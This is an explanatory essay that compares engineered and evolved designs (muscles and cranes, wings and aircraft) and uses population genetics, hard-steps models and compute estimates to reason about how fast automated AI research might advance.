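# Human engineering compared with evolution as evidence about the speed of automated AI research

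## What is being compared and why it bears on AI research

Natural selection has produced wings, eyes, muscles, livers and brains. Human engineers have built aircraft, cameras, motors, chemical plants and computers, which do some of the same jobs. People who try to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) compare the two sets of designs because the human brain is an evolved design that engineers are trying to match with machines. If engineers usually took a certain amount of time to match an evolved design, or usually ended up outperforming it or falling short of it by a certain amount, forecasters could use that pattern to estimate how far and how fast machine cognition will advance.

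Human engineering has an uneven record against evolution. A common summary is that machines outperform organisms in flight, computation and chemistry but do worse in perception and motor control. How accurate that summary is depends a good deal on what one measures.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, published a plan for such a comparison. Its *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) lists 32 candidate problems, including hovering, pumping blood, detecting light, sticking to surfaces and storing energy. A problem qualifies if better performance would be useful to engineers and favored by natural selection. For each problem, the group planned to find the best evolved and engineered designs, collect data on their performance, and track the performance of engineered designs over time. It had no results when it published the plan, but it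 later calculated figures for a few early aircraft.

Under the plan, the more similar the answers are across different problems, the more strongly AI Impacts would expect AI to follow the same pattern. An uneven record is therefore weak evidence about AI unless someone can explain why the answers differ and say which group of problems cognition resembles.

### The argument in steps

The reasoning that leads from wings and muscles to AI research has four steps.

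1. Evolution and engineers worked on many of the same problems, and engineers passed the evolved designs at different speeds in different domains. In some domains they still trail.
2. The human brain is an evolved design, so cognition is one of these problems.
3. AI research is the engineering effort directed at that problem, and AI systems may come to carry out the research themselves.
4. The engineering record may therefore indicate how quickly cognition could improve past the human level.

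One objection is that engineers and evolution may not have faced the same problem, even where the results look alike. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of wheels in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. A wheeled vehicle on a road easily outperforms any animal, but no animal could build the roads first. Christiano thought that most of the clear human victories have a simple explanation like this. Such victories are poor evidence about whether engineers or evolution are better at searching for designs, because the engineers also changed the conditions.

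AI developers change the conditions too. A person can take in only so much data in a lifetime, and Christiano described this shortage as an engineering constraint that developers can relax by giving an artificial neural network far more. That makes the comparison unfair as a test of how clever the brain's design is, but it is a legitimate advantage when the aim is to predict what AI systems will be able to do.

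Calling the brain an evolved design doesn't specify what engineers have to match. Christiano offered two analogies: evolution as a training run that produces the adult human, or evolution as the designer of a learning algorithm that then learns over one human life. He used both but thought neither was very good. The second fits questions about AI research better, because researchers spend much of their time on how systems learn. Matching the brain would then mean finding a method that learns as well as a person does, which is harder to show than a high score on some task.

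AI differs from every other entry in the record because it may automate its own research. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of human AI researchers, from choosing experiments to drawing conclusions. An AI system that can do this work could help build its successor, which no aircraft has ever done. But research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Christiano therefore expected progress to slow if the number of researchers stayed fixed. He thought the field had kept up its pace by growing, with twice as many people working on the problems each time they became twice as hard. AI researchers might keep that growth going after the supply of people runs out. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence that such feedback loops could overcome the diminishing returns and speed up AI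 progress considerably. If they are right, speed estimates based only on the record of human engineers would be too low.

In late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research. They do not do all of the work, and trials on open-ended research problems have given mixed results.

### Three kinds of measure

People who say that a machine beats an animal may mean any of three things. The first is that the machine does something the animal cannot do at all, as when a rocket reaches orbit. Animals can also beat machines in this sense, and Christiano gave the examples of bone and spider silk, which engineers could not make. The second is that the machine has better absolute performance, such as a higher top speed or a greater maximum load, regardless of the resources used. The third is that it performs better per unit of energy, mass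 or money.

Whether human engineering or evolution is ahead can depend on the measure, as with cranes and muscles. The SGC-250, a crane built by the heavy-lifting company Sarens, can lift 5,000 tonnes, according to the company's *Hinkley Point C Nuclear Plant*. That is a weight of about 49 million newtons. Rospars and Meyer-Vernet (2016), in *Force per cross-sectional area from molecules to muscles*, put the pull of a large muscle with a cross-section of about 20 square centimetres at roughly 500 newtons. In absolute force, the crane is ahead by a factor of about 100,000.

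The crane falls behind when force is divided by mass. It lifts less than its own ballast, which can reach 5,200 tonnes according to Crane Briefing's *Big Carl ready for action*. A horned dung beetle can pull 1,141 times its own weight, according to *Measuring the Strength of the Horned Passalus Beetle, Odontotaenius disjunctus*. Pulling a load and lifting it are different tasks, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but on this measure the beetle leads by a factor of more than 1,000. Forecasters count such factors in orders of magnitude (OOM), each of which is a factor of ten. The crane is five orders of magnitude ahead of the muscle in force, but three behind the beetle in force relative to weight.

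The beetle's lead comes more from its small size than from its muscles. Rospars and Meyer-Vernet collected measurements on about 265 biological motors, from single molecules to whole muscles, and found that a typical one exerts about 200 kilopascals (200,000 newtons per square metre of cross-section), regardless of the animal's size. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its muscles have four times the cross-section and so four times the force, but its body weighs eight times as much, so its strength relative to its weight halves. In general, force grows as *L*² and mass as *L*³, where *L* is length, so force per unit of mass falls as 1/*L*.

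A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The horned passalus beetle, which weighs one or two grams, can pull 20 grams in the open and eight times as much inside a wooden tunnel like the ones it lives in. At best, then, a one-gram beetle pulls 160 times its weight. A beetle enlarged to the mass of the crane's counterweight would be about 1,700 times longer. By the rule above, it could pull less than a tenth of its own weight, so the crane would again be stronger.

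Engineers can compare the force of motors of different sizes by dividing it by mass to the power of two thirds, since force grows as the square of length and mass as the cube. Hess, Katira and Rodriguez (2024), in *The force has limits*, report that muscles, single molecular motors and human-made motors all cluster around 1,000 newtons per kg^(2/3), so neither evolution nor engineering is ahead on this measure. They suspect that the common limit comes partly from narrow parts that have to carry the whole force. The crankshaft of one car engine takes up less than 1% of the engine's cross-section, and the force-bearing filaments in muscle take up less than 3% of the muscle's. A crane gets around the limit with gears and pulleys, which multiply force but reduce speed.

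The same choice of measure arises with AI. A laboratory that wants one very hard problem solved cares about absolute performance and may be willing to pay almost any electricity bill, while one that wants to run a million artificial researchers at once has to care about the cost of each. An AI system could surpass human researchers in absolute performance years before it does so in performance relative to cost, and these two advances would affect the pace of research differently.

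### Three questions about the record

*Parity* is the point at which an engineered design equals the best evolved one on a stated measure. People who cite the engineering record tend to conflate three questions about it.

The *catch-up time* is the time from the first serious attempts at a problem to parity with evolution. It depends on which attempts count as serious and on how many people worked on the problem, so a short catch-up time may reflect a large budget as much as an easy problem.

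The *performance gap* is the ratio between the performance of the best engineered design and that of the best evolved design at a stated date. The date matters because engineered designs change from year to year, while evolved ones hardly change.

One question is how fast progress went after engineers matched the evolved design. They may have quickly gone far beyond it, or they may have stalled just above it because both designs had reached the same physical limit.

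Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Suppose engineers took a century to match the performance of one organ, then doubled their own performance every two years. Twenty years after matching it, they would be ahead by a factor of 1,024. Suppose that with another organ they reached a tenth of the evolved performance within five years and then made no further progress. A forecaster who looked only at the early years would have wrongly expected engineers to do better with the second organ.

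AI Impacts set five questions for its project. The first is how long engineers take to reach half of evolution's best performance, then to match, double and triple it. The second is what the curve of progress looks like around the point of matching. The third is how the first designs to match evolution's performance compare with it per unit of energy or mass, and the fourth is how long engineers then need to find a design that is also more efficient. The last is how closely the first successful designs resemble the evolved ones. The questions about efficiency imply that a technology can match evolution in absolute performance at one date and in efficiency at a later one.

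Because people differ so much in cognitive skill, comparisons of cognition involve a further quantity, the time machines take to cross the human range. AI Impacts found that programs for English draughts took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. A forecaster who defines parity as matching the average player will therefore get a different date, and a different picture of later progress, from one who defines it as matching the champion.

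The pace after parity is the most relevant of the three questions to automated AI research, because that scenario begins with AI systems that can already do a human researcher's work. The time to parity and the size of the gap are more relevant to when the scenario might begin.

### Units for computation and learning

Comparisons between brains and AI systems usually measure work in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers make a modern AI system by *training* it, which means running a large amount of data through a computer and gradually adjusting the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. The total number of operations this takes is called training compute. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, explained that a system with ten times as many parameters also needs about ten times as much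 data to make the best use of them, so training it takes 100 times as many FLOP.

Better methods can substitute for more computation. *Training efficiency* describes how little computation a developer needs to bring a system to a given level of ability. *Effective compute* is the computation used for training multiplied by the gains in training efficiency since some base year. If a laboratory trains a system with 10²⁶ FLOP, and its methods need only a tenth of the computation that the base year's methods would have needed, its effective compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. Research on software raises training efficiency, so automated researchers could increase effective compute without waiting for new chip factories.

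In the interview, Christiano used the engineering record to reach an estimate in these units. Christiano had informally compared solar panels with leaves, motors with muscles and cameras with eyes, and had the impression that human products are typically about 1,000 times more expensive to make, or 1,000 times heavier, for the same performance. The gap was largest for the energy used in manufacture, at five or six orders of magnitude. Machine learning systems also learn less efficiently than people, who need much less data to become experts. Christiano reasoned that a gap of three or four orders of magnitude in learning would be in line with the other cases and would imply a training run of around 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 50 times Patel's figure of roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which OpenAI had not published.

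Christiano called the investigation a "pretty insane seeming exercise" and expected most people to object to the choice of cases. Even with better cases, an estimate of this form uses a performance gap to guess only when AI systems will reach the human level. Estimating how fast they would improve after that requires domains in which engineers have already passed the evolved design, and measurements of the engineers' progress since then.

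## How natural selection searches and how engineers search

Biologists can use population genetics to calculate how quickly natural selection improves a design, which gives forecasters a comparison that does not depend on which organs and machines they pick.

Selection works on mutations, the copying errors that arise when organisms reproduce. Suppose a useful mutation gives its bearers on average 1 + *s* times as many offspring as the rest of the population, where *s* is the mutation's fitness advantage. At first only one individual carries the mutation, and that individual may leave no offspring for unrelated reasons. The mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population is therefore small, about 2*s*. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm.

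Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, worked through these formulas in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). He took an advantage of 3%, which is large for a mutation. In a population of 500,000, ln(*N*) is about 13.1, so the mutation takes 2 × 13.1 / 0.03, or about 875 generations, to spread. That is 17,500 years at 20 years per generation. Population size makes little difference, since the mutation would still take 768 generations in a population of 100,000. The size of the advantage matters much more. A mutation with a 1% advantage takes 2,763 generations to spread through a population of a million.

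All this assumes that the mutation spreads, but a mutation with an advantage *s* of 3% has only a 6% chance of spreading, estimated as 2*s*. A commenter on *seq rerun evolutions are stupid but work anyways*, a later discussion of the post, pointed out that 2*s* is an approximation for small advantages and large populations. The fuller formula is (1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*)), where *N* is the population size, and it gives 5.8% in this example.

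A lost mutation can occur again, but the wait may be long. Yudkowsky estimated that in a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million genetic letters, a particular mutation occurs about once in a hundred generations. If each occurrence has a 6% chance of taking hold, it would take about 1,700 generations on average before one did, nearly twice as long as the mutation then needs to spread.

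### Parts that depend on other parts

Selection can spread many mutations at once if each is useful by itself, but it is much slower when one depends on another. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage to individuals who also carry mutation A, and none to anyone else. While only 1% of the population carries A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Once everyone carries A, the chance rises to 10%. In practice, B spreads only after A has become common, and a third mutation that needs both spreads only after B has become common too.

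Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this limit serial depth. A few hundred thousand generations separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees. If each dependent step takes about a thousand generations, there was time for only a few hundred steps in sequence. Yudkowsky used this limit to explain why a human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, even though success in competition among human ancestors probably came to depend much more on intelligence.

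Every step also has to be useful when it appears, because selection can't preserve a part for the sake of a later design. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which he says evolved on only three known occasions. He could name two of them: the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that drives a microbe through water, and ATP synthase, a molecule that makes the cell's main energy carrier. The wheel in ATP synthase is highly efficient, so poor performance doesn't explain why wheels are rare in living things. Yudkowsky attributes their rarity to a lack of useful intermediate forms, especially for a wheel that has to grow from tissue. The example is weaker for large animals, because the lack of roads, which Christiano mentioned, would explain the absence of wheels just as well.

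Engineers escape most of these limits. In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because people can plan one part in anticipation of another and change several together. Engineers can learn from a single failed test. They can also copy each other, whereas a better venom that evolves in snakes does not spread to foxes.

### Why engineering should be the easier route

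Yudkowsky built an argument about AI on this contrast. He pictures difficulty as a curve that is higher where the same additional effort yields less improvement, and he claims that the curve for engineers should lie below the one for natural selection. He expects random mutation to get stuck in places where foresight and abstract reasoning can still make progress, and he sees no reason to expect the reverse. Engineers may still be behind, because selection has a head start of hundreds of millions of years. But he finds that head start less intimidating given the 875 generations that a single good gene needs to spread.

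On this basis, Yudkowsky would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, an ancestor of modern humans from about 1.8 million years ago, and then needed another 90 years to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. His reason is that natural selection took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so engineers who could build an *erectus* brain would already have built nearly all the parts of a human one.

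Nervous systems are at least 560 million years old. If engineers divided their time in the same proportion as selection did, they would follow 80 years of work on the first stage with about three months on the second. Yudkowsky made no such forecast, and the figure is far too precise, but the calculation shows how much the prediction depends on treating evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty.

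Time would be a poor measure of how much selection took place if selection for intelligence became much stronger in the later period. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that it became a thousand times stronger, so that the last 1.8 million years contained as much selection on brains as all of the time before. He answered that if improvements to the brain had become very hard to find, each new mutation would have brought only a tiny advantage, and such mutations hardly ever spread. By the formulas he used, a mutation with a 0.1% advantage in a population of 500,000 has a 0.2% chance of spreading and needs about 26,000 generations to do so. Only about 90,000 generations have passed since *Homo erectus*, enough for three such mutations to spread one after another.

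This is a good argument about reproduction, but it doesn't settle the question about intelligence. A mutation that made someone slightly cleverer might lead to many more children because everyone prefers the cleverest available mate. It would then spread quickly even though it improved the brain very little. Yudkowsky accepted this for theories of runaway sexual selection and said it should lower estimates of how far the evolutionary gains would carry over to an AI. Competition for status could have the same effect. An AI system trying to solve a scientific problem gains no similar advantage from being slightly better than other systems.

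He also argued that improvements in cognition did not keep getting harder, because humans are so far ahead of other species. If each improvement had been harder than the last, other species should have had time to catch up, much as millions of species are poisonous and none has gained a comparable lead over the rest. But humans may be ahead because they drove their nearest competitors to extinction, as they may have done with the Neanderthals, and kept other species from taking up the same way of life.

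The most direct objection is that the two curves may have different shapes. Getting to *Homo erectus* might have been very hard for selection and only moderately hard for engineers, while the last step was moderately hard for both. Engineers could then find every stage easier than selection did and still need 80 years for the first stage and 90 for the second. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible but thought it improbable, because there is no evidence for that particular irregularity. He also wrote that the relation between the curves must be irregular somewhere. I think that is reason enough to trust the bound more than the prediction about the last step.

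### The possibility of hidden luck

The argument so far assumes that human intelligence was not a fluke of natural selection, but it might have been. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares two extreme cases, one in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. In either case, people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, because the other planets would have no one to observe them.

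*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) sets out the same reasoning for the origin of life, which goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter. If observers are certain to find that life exists on Earth, whether life starts easily or hardly ever, this evidence has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then leaves the original probabilities unchanged. The paper objects that Carter's argument faces a known puzzle about old evidence, in which a fact that everyone already knew seems unable to support any theory, even when it plainly does.

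Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom compared two rules using an imagined coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms; if tails, a thousand. You know the setup, and you learn that your room is among the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who exist. Your chance of being in one of those ten rooms was 100% if the coin landed heads and 1% if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and the two equally likely afterward.

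The second rule makes the evolution of intelligence look easy almost regardless of the evidence. If intelligence evolved easily, there would be 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us, so the rule multiplies the odds that it did by that factor. Shulman and Bostrom noted that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose multiplying the probability that a particular observer exists by the probability of drawing that observer from everyone who exists, which removes the bias toward crowded universes. They conclude that the early start of life on Earth does not rule out life being rare.

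For AI, though, the origin of life matters less than what happened after the first nervous systems, because developers don't have to begin with chemistry. Shulman and Bostrom found some evidence from this later period that is hard to attribute to luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants became clever on separate lines of descent too. Observers must find that every step toward their own intelligence happened at least once, but they need not find similar steps in other lineages.

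The evidence is limited because all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, which may have had some lucky feature that made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, already present in the common ancestor. It is also uncertain whether a crow's way of thinking could scale up to the human level, which no other living species has reached.

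### Hard steps

The timing of evolution provides another check. Carter called a step hard if its expected waiting time is long compared with the period in which a planet can support life. A planet that completes several such steps has been lucky, and this luck affects when the steps occur. Yudkowsky illustrated the effect with people who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which would take ten or a hundred hours on average. Among the few who succeed, a hundred-hour lock takes no longer on average than a ten-hour lock, and they open the locks at roughly even intervals.

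The model also limits the number of hard steps. The chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*, so of the planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, a fraction (*t*/*T*)^*n* will have finished by time *t*. Carter assumed that humans appeared about halfway through Earth's habitable period, which makes this fraction 50% for one step, 25% for two and 12.5% for three. He settled on one or two. Later estimates give Earth only about another billion habitable years, which means that humans appeared about four fifths of the way through. With seven steps the fraction is then 0.8^7, or 21%, which is not low enough to rule out seven.

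Shulman and Bostrom inferred that at most one hard step has occurred in the six million years since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thought the interval from *Australopithecus*, an earlier human ancestor, to *Homo sapiens* was too short for even one. If seven hard steps occurred in 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given step took six million years or less is under 1%. But a step can be completed within a short interval that follows a very long wait. If everything needed for the last step was in place hundreds of millions of years ago, and many animal lineages never completed it, the model would still allow our recent ancestors to have completed it by luck.

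*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) surveys lists of proposed hard steps, and the origin of *Homo sapiens* appears on every one. The other four most popular candidates are the origins of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells and animals. The average interval between the five is 0.84 billion years, and the longest is two or three times the shortest, as the hard-steps model predicts.

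Mills and colleagues propose instead that no step was hard. Each could not happen until the environment could support it, and complex cells and animals could not have lived on the early Earth. A step that seems to have happened only once was also not necessarily improbable. The first organisms to take it may have crowded out later ones, or other examples may have died out without a trace. The ancestors of algae and plants acquired their photosynthetic organelles more than a billion years ago. Biologists long regarded this as a unique event, until they recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* had independently acquired similar structures only 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out in the distant past, nobody would have recognized them as a second case.

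Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If their alternative is right, evolutionary time overstates the difficulty of design, because much of it passed before the planet had become habitable enough for the next steps. That would be encouraging for engineers, who can create the conditions they need in a laboratory. It would also weaken the support for Yudkowsky's prediction about *Homo erectus*, since part of the long first stage was not spent on finding better brains. But the half billion years or more since the first nervous systems would still be far longer than the last 1.8 million.

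A step that was hard for evolution need not be hard for engineers. Yudkowsky pointed out that complex cells and multicellular bodies may each have taken about a billion years to evolve, while engineers have had no comparable trouble making complex things out of complex parts. Self-replication is a possible counterexample, since it is also a plausible hard step and engineers had not built a fully self-replicating system when he wrote. He suggested that if there were a hidden hard step on the way to mice, many different AI projects would get stuck at about the same level below a mouse, and could then study real mice for the answer.

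### Estimates of evolution's computation

If evolving intelligence did not require extraordinary luck, engineers could in principle produce it by simulating evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects, which would have 10²⁴ neurons in total if each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. They multiplied this by ten to account for all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP to simulate one second of activity. To run 10²⁵ such neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to perform 10³⁷ FLOP per second.

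Neuron models vary greatly in detail, so Shulman and Bostrom gave a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶. At the rate computers were then improving, even the bottom of the range was about a century away.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a draft report on forecasting AI from biological quantities. She put the total computation done by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution at about 10⁴¹ FLOP, a figure forecasters call the evolution anchor. This is toward the lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over a year. Cotra's figure is 14 orders of magnitude above the 10²⁷ FLOP training run that Christiano inferred from the engineering record. She used it mainly as an upper bound on the computation needed to produce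 transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

Engineers have good reason to expect to need much less computation. Computers run on electricity, so their designers don't have to rediscover how a cell obtains energy. Much of the power of natural selection went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Natural selection often didn't favor intelligence, because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they saw no good way to tell which.

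The estimate also omits some computation, because it covers nervous systems but not the bodies or surroundings in which selection tested them. Evolution took place in the real world, and simulating a world in detail would take an enormous amount of computation. If human intelligence also took rare luck, engineers might have to simulate many planets to be sure of success. The evolution anchor is therefore a rough upper limit for one particular method, and it is very little evidence of how much computation a cleverer method would need.

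AI laboratories trained the systems that now write most of their code without repeating anything like the evolutionary search. Performing 10⁴¹ FLOP in a year would require a computer capable of 3 × 10³³ FLOP per second, which nobody has. The anchor is now of interest mostly as a record of how forecasters once tried to put a limit on the problem.

### Training run or algorithm designer

People disagree about which part of evolution corresponds to which part of AI development. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Christiano tested his two analogies for evolution, the training run and the algorithm designer, by comparing sizes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, far fewer than the parameters in a neural network with 100 trillion of them. The genome is too small to contain most of what an adult knows, so it is a poor counterpart to a trained network.

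Compared with a learning algorithm, however, the genome is very large. Christiano guessed that a compressed description of how to train a modern AI system would take only hundreds of thousands of bytes. He was willing to assume that around 100 million letters of the genome matter for the comparison. Patel objected that a fair count would have to include the programming language, compilers and operating system the AI program relies on, since the genome also has to specify the body's basic machinery. Neither knew how much of the genome shapes the brain. Christiano still thought evolution had put far more optimization into making a brain that works well over a lifetime than current training puts into a network.

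Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also favors comparing the genome to the program that a developer writes. He expects people to design the learning algorithm, as they design other software, rather than leave an automated search to find it. A person's learning over one lifetime then corresponds to the training of one AI system. On this view, the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP would be the compute that evolution used for a research program, and human researchers do research differently.

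Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, makes a stronger objection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. He responds to people who expect AI abilities to jump suddenly during training, as human abilities jumped ahead of evolution. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes carry over to the next generation. Humans avoid this loss by passing knowledge on through culture.

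Pope roughly estimated how much difference that could make. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The numbers are guesses, and the estimate counts a brain update as equal to an evolutionary one, although Pope thinks brain updates are probably better. But the ratio is so large that culture would still be faster even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

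AI developers put most of their computation into a few large training runs, rather than training billions of short-lived learners and deleting each one after a single outer step. Pope concludes that they have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover, so the human jump gives no reason to expect a similar one in AI. He thinks fast progress could come from AI systems that contribute to AI research, but he would estimate its speed from evidence about AI development. He expects a smaller relative jump than the one culture gave to humans.

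Pope's account also changes how to interpret the short interval between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky read it as a sign that better brains remained easy to find. If culture caused most of the gain in human abilities, those abilities could have risen enormously with little further improvement in the brain. The interval would then be weaker evidence about how hard it is to design a mind. Developers would instead have an easier time because they can train a system on the writings of the whole species from the beginning.

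### Where the bound could fail

The estimates of evolution's computation show that engineers can't always use natural selection's method at the same cost. If they could, Yudkowsky's bound would be secure. Selection ran its trials on vast numbers of real organisms in parallel, and nobody had to pay for the equipment. Engineers need far fewer trials when they understand the problem, but when they don't, they may be worse off than selection, which works without understanding.

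Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2007 post argued that trial and error can beat deliberate design when tests are easy to run and nobody understands the system well. They cited genetic algorithms, which mutate candidate solutions and keep the best. Yudkowsky replied that such programs do about as well as people at adjusting a shape or writing a few dozen lines of code, but fail badly at anything much larger. Modern AI training falls between the two methods. People design the learning procedure, and an automatic process then adjusts parameters whose individual roles nobody planned. Unlike a genetic algorithm, that process calculates which direction of change will help, so it avoids much of the waste of random mutation.

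The bound could also fail because of dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom imagined an early type of nervous system that spreads quickly, occupies every niche and prevents a better type from arising. Something similar could happen to engineers if an inferior approach to AI attracted all the money and talent. Shulman and Bostrom thought people would be better than evolution at escaping dead ends, since a person can abandon a design and start again.

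It is hard to say what observation would refute the bound. When engineers trail an organism, as with self-replicating machines, a defender of the bound can always attribute the lag to selection's head start. A better test would be a step that took selection little time but took engineers a very long time. The last step to *Homo sapiens* looks like such a test, but it works only if engineers pass through the earlier stages in roughly the same way.

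Yudkowsky saw this difficulty. If engineers took as long over the last step as over all the earlier ones, he would conclude that they had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain. Chess programs had already surpassed people at chess by methods of little use for anything else. His prediction was about engineers who build an *erectus* brain. AI developers have taken another route, and their systems could write essays and computer code before anyone had built a robot as nimble as a chimpanzee.

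## Flight measured against birds and insects

Aeroplanes are the usual example of engineers matching an evolved ability by a different method, since airliners fly without flapping their wings. Flight is also the best-measured case. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), part of the group's wider project on evolved and engineered designs, compares the energy efficiency of two animals and nine machines.

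### Two measures of efficiency

The researchers calculated how far each flyer travels per unit of energy, in metres per kilojoule (m/kJ). They also multiplied that distance by the flyer's mass to get a score in kilogram-metres per joule (kg·m/J). Heavy flyers score poorly on distance alone, but the second measure accounts for the weight they move.

They chose the cases informally. They began with the Boeing 747-400, a late-1980s airliner, and two animals known for long journeys, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. With mass included, the three scores were surprisingly close, so the researchers looked for machines that use very little fuel. They added the paramotor, a paraglider with a propeller motor on the pilot's back, and two record breakers. The Gossamer Albatross crossed the English Channel on its pilot's muscle power, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane,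 crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. They also included several other planes, for reasons they could no longer reconstruct when they wrote up the results. They wanted to include very small drones but found no data.

| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.0078 |
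| P-51 Mustang | 0.25–0.50 | 0.073–0.092 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 0.086–0.16 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.080–0.18 |

On distance alone, the monarch beats the best machine, the model aeroplane, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000. When mass is included, the best machine is the 747, which the albatross beats by a factor of two to eight.

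Fernandez (2020) calculated the 747's scores from its fuel use and weight. The plane burns 10.77 kg of fuel per kilometre on a medium-haul flight, and aviation fuel holds about 44 megajoules per kilogram. The plane therefore uses 10.77 × 44 = 474 megajoules per kilometre, which means it travels 0.0021 metres per kilojoule. Multiplying by its empty weight of 183,523 kg gives 0.39 kg·m/J, and multiplying by its maximum take-off weight of 396,893 kg gives 0.83. The true figure must be above 0.39, because the empty weight leaves out the fuel and passengers. If it is near 0.83, the albatross scores only about two to four times as high.

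The albatross calculation also leaves out the energy that the bird gets from the wind, counting only the energy from its food. In *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight* (2020), Fernandez divided the bird's average ground speed of 12 metres per second by the 0.050 kilojoules per second that its body uses in flight, which gives 240 m/kJ. The bird's mass of 5.9 to 12.7 kg gives the other score. But an albatross hardly flaps its wings. It gains energy from updrafts and from differences in wind speed near the surface of the sea, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *New Research Unlocks Clues About the Iconic Flight of the Wandering Albatross* (2022). According to National Geographic's *how giant birds can fly nearly 10 000 miles in one go*, this kind of soaring provides about ten times the propulsive force that the bird could produce by flapping.

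### Why small flyers go farther on the same energy

The physicist David MacKay explained the mechanics of flight in a 2008 book chapter, reproduced in Life Itself's *Planes II*. A plane or bird uses energy both to stay up, by throwing air downward, and to push through the air against drag. At higher speeds, staying up takes less force because the flyer meets more air each second, but drag increases. At the most efficient speed, the two forces are equal, and their total is the flyer's weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, which depends on its shape.

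Force is the same thing as energy per unit of distance. If *m* is the flyer's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), *L/D* the lift-to-drag ratio and *ε* the share of the fuel's energy that the engine turns into thrust, then

distance per energy = *ε* × (*L/D*) / (*m* × *g*)

mass × distance per energy = *ε* × (*L/D*) / *g*

Mass appears in the first formula but cancels out of the second. A flyer with half the mass and the same shape and engine efficiency goes twice as far on the same energy, but its score with mass included stays the same. MacKay used typical values of one third for *ε* and 20 for *L/D*, which give a score of 0.68 kg·m/J for a flyer of any size. That is within Fernandez's calculated range for the 747.

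The monarch butterfly's lead is therefore mostly due to its low weight. The two scores for the Spirit of Butts' Farm imply a mass of 2.7 to 5 kg, which is 4,500 to 8,300 times the monarch's 0.6 grams and close to the factor by which the monarch leads it. The monarch flies around eight orders of magnitude farther than the 747 per unit of energy, but a swarm of monarchs as heavy as the plane would use more energy than the plane over the same distance.

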